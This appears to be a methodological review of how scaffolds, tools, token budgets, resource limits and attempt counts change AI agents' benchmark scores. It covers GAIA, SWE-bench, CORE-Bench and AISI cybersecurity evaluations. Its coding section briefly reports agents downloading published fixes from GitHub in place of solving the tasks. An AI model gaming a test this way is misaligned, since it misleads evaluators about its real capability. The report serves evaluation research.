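When two developers publish different scores on a test, they have usually used different models and different scaffolds, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed to the gap. Researchers can separate the two effects by running one model on one set of tasks and changing only the scaffold, its tools or its prompt. Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use coding tests or general agent tests. The same model's scores with different scaffolds have differed by anywhere from almost nothing to 44 percentage points.

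### The GAIA experiment

Starace (2026) preregistered the experiment reported in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

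Each model ran in three scaffolds. ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model drafts a plan, carries it out with tools and rates its own answer, then starts another round if the rating is poor. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and follows it.

For each model, Starace calculated the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds. A software fault ended some of the Claude models' runs early, so the table gives the gaps with and without those runs. All figures are in percentage points.

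| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, without faulty runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without faulty runs | Level 2, without faulty runs or ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
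| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace correctly predicted that at least one model would have a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1; Haiku's was 23.3. The smallest gaps in the table are weaker evidence that the scaffold matters. Each gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so chance would produce some gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. Judging by Starace's confidence intervals for pairs of scaffolds, chance alone would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about 4 points at either level. Its gaps were 3.8 and 5.8 points, so the scaffold may have made no difference to GPT-5.5.

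An API fault makes the Claude gaps uncertain. Partway through the study, Anthropic's API began returning an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, which ended 314 attempts early, none of them in ReAct. For Opus at Level 2, this removed 43 of 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 of 258 in planner-then-executor. The gap for Opus is 14 points if these attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is probably too generous, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed a long conversation, and long conversations tend to come from hard questions. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

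Starace had also predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps, since a capable model should need less help from its scaffold. Scaffold effects did differ significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the direction he expected. Without the faulty runs, the Level 1 gaps do shrink from Haiku, the weakest Claude model, to Opus, the strongest, but at Level 2 Opus has the largest gap of all.

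Starace offers two explanations but says he cannot tell from his data which is right. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the tasks are hard. Alternatively, Level 1 may have been too easy to show how sensitive Opus is to the scaffold, because Opus scored between 81% and 84% there in every scaffold and its score had little room to change.

A third possible explanation is that the scaffolds had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same ones, but ReAct kept its standard set, which included a web browser. The other two had a text editor and a web search tool, which used the model provider's own search service where one was available. Comparing only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor is therefore cleaner, as Starace acknowledges, and it reduces Opus's gap at Level 2 from 28 points to 1.3, while Haiku's stays at 26. The pattern at Level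 1 is similar, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 0.5 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Opus. Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, was thus by far the most sensitive of them to the choice of scaffold, much as Starace had predicted. Gemini's gap of 10.9 points at Level 2 fits the prediction less well. Rerunning ReAct with the other scaffolds' tools would show how much of Opus's gap came from the tools.

Other evidence on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold is mixed. Epoch AI reports that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. The scores of models with higher averages varied less between scaffolds when the pass mark was 0.8 (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16).

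The difference in tools also makes it harder to test Starace's third prediction, that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, excluding the faulty runs, Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models. Its leads of 5.8 points for Gemini and 1.6 points for GPT-5.5 were within the noise. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model family, but it could equally depend on how well each family works with ReAct's browser, or on the quality of each company's search service.

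His fourth prediction was that planner-then-executor would help most on questions with attached documents. The results supported this for only one of ten combinations of model and level, and excluding the faulty runs removed even that support. But this was a weak test, because only 16 questions had documents attached, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

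At Level 2, ReAct, the simplest loop, used the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt, compared with 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. In attempts where a tool returned an error, models reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor had the highest accuracy at Level 2 (86.0%) and the lowest cost per correct answer ($0.23). The most expensive combination, Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater, cost $1.20 per correct answer.

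Starace also ran every model with reasoning off. He had planned to leave it on, but the cost was hard to predict. This limits how far the results apply to current models, which developers usually test with reasoning on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly make up for the missing reasoning. If so, the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on.

### Smaller differences on coding tests

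Results from early 2025 suggested that scaffolds could have large effects on coding scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with their own simple scaffold, which offered a shell, Python and a file editor. It solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

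This comparison was not controlled, because leading scaffolds on the public leaderboard typically used more computing power and were tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing tests. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the gap would last, with the best models scoring 54% in simple scaffolds and 87% in the best ones by January 2026.

By the autumn of 2026, a simple scaffold could do nearly as well as a full product. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single shell tool. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products that have specialised tools and automatically condense long conversations. On the larger of two task sets, which had 445 scorable tasks, the average scores of four models in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent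 differed by 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Since the earlier study, developers have trained their models to work as agents, so the models probably now do much of what a scaffold once had to prompt them to do. The two studies also set different limits on how long an agent could work, which may explain part of the change.

Liu and Han did find larger differences for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because it lacked a minor feature of Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,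 OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the other 445.

Like Starace, Liu and Han switched reasoning off in one of their checks, which used a small Qwen model. The model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two products. This suggests that models without reasoning depend more on the scaffold, though 11 points on this set is only five tasks.

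Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in scores but very large differences in the number of tokens used. They compared three scaffolds with nearly identical instructions, running two models once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
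|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Each model's scores differ by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point difference comes close to statistical significance. Vats and Golev list slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations in their separate breakdown of failures, and those counts would make the largest difference 10 points.

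OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this ratio may be too high. Goose's figure for Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so Goose's count may omit much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev think differences in token accounting are one likely cause of the gap, but they consider the ratio sound because it uses the total each scaffold reported. Liu and Han priced every scaffold's tokens at the same list prices and found much smaller differences in cost. The most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model.

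Even a threefold difference in token use can affect a benchmark score if the tester limits tokens. A scaffold that uses more tokens per step will reach the limit after fewer steps, so a limit may produce different scores for two scaffolds that would otherwise perform equally well.

The scaffolds also tended to fail in different ways, whichever model they ran. In Goose, most failed attempts stopped without a finished solution. In OpenHands-SDK, the model more often submitted a wrong answer or used up its turns, and in OpenCode it more often ran out of time. A submitted wrong answer is better evidence that the model lacks a skill than an attempt that ran out of time.

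### How the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the largest difference, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They used a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a particular result. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks (94.9%) in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Opus 4.6, however, did better in CORE-Agent, where it solved all 39 tasks, than in Anthropic's Claude Code (36) or OpenCode (32).

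Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs to find out why, and found that models in CORE-Agent more often gave up on the paper's original code and tried something else. GPT-5.4, for example, read values off a rendered figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Reading a figure worked well after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time as a fallback. Across all the scaffolds, agents that fixed the specific error succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. Harder tasks may force more rewrites, but the difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. Agents made direct fixes 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

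Faults in the set-up also contributed. In at least two of the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in CORE-Agent, links to the files it needed were broken. In one of these, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault on the same task, but it recreated the links and got the right answer. So the 44-point difference for GPT-5.4 partly measures how well it copes with a broken environment, a skill the benchmark isn't meant to test.

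Opus 4.6 also had different reasoning settings, with reasoning on in Claude Code and off in the other two scaffolds, so comparing its Claude Code score with the others doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning in both Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, so the 44-point difference between its scores is more reliable evidence of that effect.

Poor connections between scaffold, model and benchmark can produce very large differences in scores. Liu and Han cite a test by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own API format and the standard one. A tester who sees only the final score could easily mistake either problem for a lack of ability.

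Some scaffolds also include steps that help a model notice its mistakes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and attributed one of the gains mainly to steps for checking work and recovering from errors. Such steps should help most where the agent can test its answer, which is easier in programming than in laboratory work.

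### Whether models do best in their makers' scaffolds

Developers can train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it, and the model may then depend on that scaffold's tools and prompts. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this when it tested six models on ten long scenarios, such as building a game in stages. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 50.8% in the research team's own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's.

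| Model | Team's own scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

The other five models scored an average of only 1.8 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in the team's, so a generally better scaffold would explain little of Opus's gain. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic optimised Opus and the scaffold for each other. They also suspect that the developers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, which gained 10.6 and 8.6 points, trained those models to work with Anthropic's scaffold. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, but a difference that small on ten scenarios is not evidence of an advantage. Li and colleagues give no confidence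 intervals, so the size of Opus's gain is also uncertain.

Thangarajah and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, provide more direct evidence on training. Models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the scores of the original models varied far less.

Even so, a model does not reliably score higher in its developer's own scaffold. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the others. Opus 5.5 may depend less on its scaffold than Opus 4.5 did. The tasks also differ, since fixing a bug requires fewer kinds of tool than building a game over several rounds of feedback.

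A developer's use of its own scaffold is therefore a reason to ask for a second result. It doesn't justify subtracting a fixed number of points, because the correction could be 20 points for one model and zero for another from the same company.

### Tools and prompts

Most of the studies above replaced whole scaffolds, so their results can't show which part made the difference. In separate tests, Liu and Han also ran Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without the shell, and in a version from a year earlier. In each case, Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. A capable model can often use one tool to do another's job, for example by editing a file from the command line, so a tool matters more when the model has no substitute for it.

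Internet access can invalidate a result. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the connection. With web access, the test would have measured the models' ability to find a published answer. The same concern applies to any public cybersecurity test built from known flaws, since descriptions of those flaws and their fixes are often online.

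A scaffold can handle so many of a task's steps that the choice of model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own data-collection benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Its standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, went through all the pages and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and all got perfect accuracy scores. When the models had to carry out those steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model had scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for two leading models.

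The "double" in the title refers to a second fault, in the marking. The original grader checked the form of a submission but not its content, so it gave invented records as many marks as correct ones. Correcting the grader would not have distinguished the models under the standard scaffold, because their submissions were identical. In a dangerous-capability test, a scaffold that automated the hard steps would likewise give a weak model a high score. That score might still be useful, because an attacker could use the same scaffold, but it would give little information about what the model adds.

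The best-controlled test of prompts is Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark. The prompts commonly used for it differ mainly in how they ask for the answer. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and some require a final line in a fixed format. Scores varied about as much between repeated runs with the same settings as between runs with different settings. Epoch AI could still have missed a real effect of a few percentage points. The lowest and highest averages it found were 74% and 80%. To detect a true difference between those two scores four times out of five, a tester would need about 770 answers per prompt if the answers were independent, and somewhat fewer if both prompts were tested on the same questions.

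In agent tests, a prompt can matter more because it can affect every step of a long attempt. But longer instructions do not necessarily help. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before each step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, yet their average scores in Liu and Han's larger test were almost the same. A short message at the right moment, such as Claude Code's request to continue a response that has been cut off, may help more.

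### How many tasks a comparison needs

Chance explains some of the largest differences in small experiments. Zhang and colleagues also ran three models on 15 τ-bench tasks in the benchmark's four standard scaffolds, with one attempt per task. GPT-4o scored 27 points higher in its best scaffold (0.667) than in its worst (0.400). But when the team reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold with the same settings, including a temperature of 0, it passed two more tasks, which raised its score by 13 points, from 0.733 to 0.867. No model had a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold came last for all three models, which is weak evidence of a real disadvantage.

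*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, has a larger set of 150 tasks. Scores for seven of its nine models differed by at most 2.3 points between scaffolds. The table lists the largest difference for any one model in each experiment, ordered from fewest tasks to most.

| Experiment | Tasks | Largest difference | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
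| Li and colleagues, AgencyBench | 10 scenarios | 24 points | unknown; no intervals |
| Zhang and colleagues, τ-bench | 15 | 27 points | yes |
| Nadgir and colleagues, CORE-Bench | 39 | 44 points | no |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 45 | 14 points | possibly; largest of 21 comparisons |
| Vats and Golev, Terminal-Bench Pro | 50 | 8 points | possibly |
| Starace, GAIA Level 2 | 86, three attempts each | 20 to 28 points | no |
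| *InfoOrgBench* | 150 | 5 points | unlikely |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 445 | 9 points | no |

The two largest sets of tasks produced two of the three smallest differences, partly because scores on small tests vary widely and chance tends to inflate the largest of many differences. But the scaffold can also have a large real effect, as it did on CORE-Bench and GAIA. Both involve varied work such as installing software, reading figures or searching the web, and a scaffold can handle each well or badly. SWE-bench Verified tasks are more alike, and scaffold developers have had years to adapt to them.

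Dangerous-capability tests in cybersecurity are mostly small, and researchers have measured scaffold effects on them less often. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of only 11 points between simple and leading scaffolds on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to improve Cybench scores. A better scaffold could therefore still raise scores substantially, even where the measured or forecast gap is small.

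Measuring the effect on Cybench would also take repeated runs. Liu and Han calculate that a single run of 45 tasks in each scaffold would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Cybench has slightly fewer tasks, so a developer that ran it once in a second scaffold and found no significant change could have missed an effect of that size.

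## Experiments that change token limits, time, hardware or the number of attempts

An agent that is close to a correct solution still scores zero if the tester stops it first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for GPT-5.5 on AISI's six cybersecurity tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

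Limits on tokens, turns, time and memory end attempts in different ways. A token limit often counts the conversation that the scaffold resends at each turn as well as the new text, so late turns use far more of the limit than early ones. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens, and doubling the limit to 10 million would allow only about 40 more turns. A turn limit counts each turn equally, however short, so it penalises agents that work in many small steps. A time limit depends partly on how quickly the developer's servers respond. An agent that runs out of memory may lose its whole container in the middle of a step that would otherwise have worked.

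### Memory and processor limits

The best experiment on hardware began when Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors affected as many as 6% of tasks. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, traced the problem to how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the level of use at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

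Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
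| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Fewer crashes explain only part of the 6-point difference. Between the last two settings, errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by nearly 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than 2 of those points must have come from attempts that had previously run to the end and failed. Segato attributes these additional successes to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

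Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score rose by only about 2. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent was not approaching a working solution. Over the whole range, fewer crashes can account for at most about 3.6 points of the 6-point gain. If fewer than half of the attempts that no longer crashed succeeded, as Segato's account implies, fewer crashes account for less than 2.7 points, and new approaches produced most of the gain.

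Resource limits can also favour one model over another. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit favours the second approach, though both work when memory is plentiful. Anthropic found that resource limits affected scores in the same direction across several Claude models, though by different amounts, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

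The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Segato advises testers to set the kill level far enough above the reserved amount to prevent accidental crashes, but not so far that scores rise by more than the noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that level was three times the recommended amount, the ceiling Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April. He also advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps smaller than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their resource settings.

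Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0, and Segato ran the calibration experiments. The team first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor capacity than they needed, then chose lower settings that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. In version 2.0, the limits ranged from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The team's announcement gives no figures for memory or processors. The team classifies any change in an agent's resources as a major version change, so testers must rerun their models.

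Leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the model's maximum output length. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time limit and the output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. If both runs made five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, Sonnet 5 averaged about 65 million tokens per attempt and Opus 5 about 20 million. A limit of 30 million tokens per attempt would therefore cut off many more of Sonnet 5's attempts than Opus 5's.

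Testers must also decide how to count attempts that crash for reasons unrelated to the limits, as with the faulty Claude runs in Starace's experiment. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models tried to break into a hardened simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its success rate is 100% if the interrupted attempt is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure.

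### How cybersecurity scores rise with tokens

A tester can measure the effect of a token limit without running the test separately at each limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, ran long attempts and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the score at any limit t is then

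S(t) = (number of attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (number of attempts).

This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. An agent that knew it had few tokens might take shortcuts, so the calculated score could differ somewhat from the score in a test actually run with that limit.

Cybersecurity scores kept rising when testers raised the limits far above their usual levels. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, published results from attempts of up to 50 million tokens (AISI) and 1,000 turns (Irregular). AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the higher limits.

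McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models, and found that all ten curves of score against token budget were still rising at 50 million tokens. However, they counted a curve as rising if it grew by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A gain of about 0.3 points from that doubling is enough to meet this threshold, so some of the ten curves could be nearly flat for practical purposes.

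The runs of up to 100 million tokens come from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, then the next best model, averaged 16.

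McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on this range, including a newer version of Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had stopped improving, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had little left to complete. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's plateau. For three of the older models, AISI made about 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so a bend in their curves after 10 million may partly reflect the smaller sample.

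Token limits cut off the longest tasks first. For 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled human takes. The number of tokens rose with human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

Token limits have a large effect on time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. For leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the higher limit. If time horizons doubled every four months at 2.5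 million tokens, they would double every two and a half months at 50 million. A government that saw only the results at the lower limit would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used one simple scaffold, which summarised the earlier conversation when it grew too long. The table compares scores at the top of the usual range of budgets with scores at the largest budget they tried. The last column, calculated from the others, puts the gains on a common scale.

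| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

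McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above their usual levels does little to improve scores on either coding test, SWE-Bench Pro or Terminal-Bench. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, though, the gain was small mainly because they extended the budget by only 37%. Scores there were still rising almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although the FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

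The scoring was also more lenient than on ordinary benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct. In half the attempts, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Such feedback, like pass@k, suits cybersecurity better than medicine or laboratory work.

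AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. This fits the flat curve on HealthBench, where the model writes medical advice and cannot test it. Extra tokens may also help little on written biology tests, but none of the seven benchmarks covered hazardous biology.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found earlier limits. It tested ten models on *General AgentBench*, a new benchmark covering several kinds of agent work, and all ten stopped benefiting from longer attempts at some point. The study excluded methods that compress the conversation, which AISI used in its long attempts. Some of the plateaus may therefore come from an overfull context window, and a scaffold that summarises the history could delay them.

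*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of solutions instead of counting solved tasks. It used Elo, the rating scale used in chess, to compare four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but their gains per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. The study compared these gains with those from independent repeated attempts, which are exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase. If one person draws ten solutions and another draws one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be among the ten, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. Once an agent gains less than that from continuing, starting again would be a better use of tokens, provided that someone can pick out the best result.

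### Whether the order of models changes

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, larger budgets mostly widened the gaps between models without reversing their order. Newer models scored higher at the largest budget and gained more from each increase. The correlation between release date and each of these measures was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model beat every older one. But AISI found that, within a benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, so two testers who chose different tasks could get different rankings.

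Rankings are more likely to reverse between models from different companies. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, limited agents to 15, 30 or 50 messages. Claude models improved most as the limit rose. Gemini models started strongly but gained less, and GPT models levelled off earlier. A 15-message limit therefore disadvantages Claude models compared with a 50-message limit, and can reverse a close ranking.

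Whether a test limits tokens or money also affects the comparison. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. For the price of one Opus attempt, a tester could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Equal token limits are suitable for comparing how well models use tokens, but an attacker with a fixed amount of money could afford more tokens with a cheaper model.

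There is less evidence on reasoning effort, but it suggests that more reasoning does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Scores on the same test kept rising, however, when models could submit more answers. On Anthropic's FrontierCode runs, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. If models peak at different effort levels, comparing them all at maximum effort could rank them differently from comparing each at its best level. Effort labels also do not correspond exactly between companies. For their "high reasoning effort" condition, McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's.

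### Choosing and reporting a budget

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very low budgets almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that wants tasks done cheaply. It may be too low for dangerous-capability tests, since an attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay more per success.

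At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average cybersecurity attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model, which is little for a major developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Readers often cannot tell where a published score lies on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards that reported results on these benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not state the number of attempts per task. Some of these tests may have had no limit, but readers would need to know that too.

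### One long attempt or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing them equally among ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest token budgets, dividing the tokens raised the average score by 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on Terminal-Bench and 3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

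Splitting a token budget into several short attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to finish the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts began to outscore one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens, but on Terminal-Bench this required between 5 and 10 million. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long one. Giving every model ten short attempts would therefore tend to narrow the newer models' lead.

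### How much scores vary between identical runs

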